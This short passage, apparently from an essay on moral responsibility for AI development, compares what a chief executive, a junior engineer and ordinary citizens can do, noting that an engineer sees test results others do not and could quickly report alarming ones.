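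The chief executive of one of these companies can delay a release, but a junior engineer usually can't, so part of the citizen's excuse applies to the engineer too. But she sees test results that neither voters nor officials see, and if a result looks alarming, she may need only ten minutes to report it.
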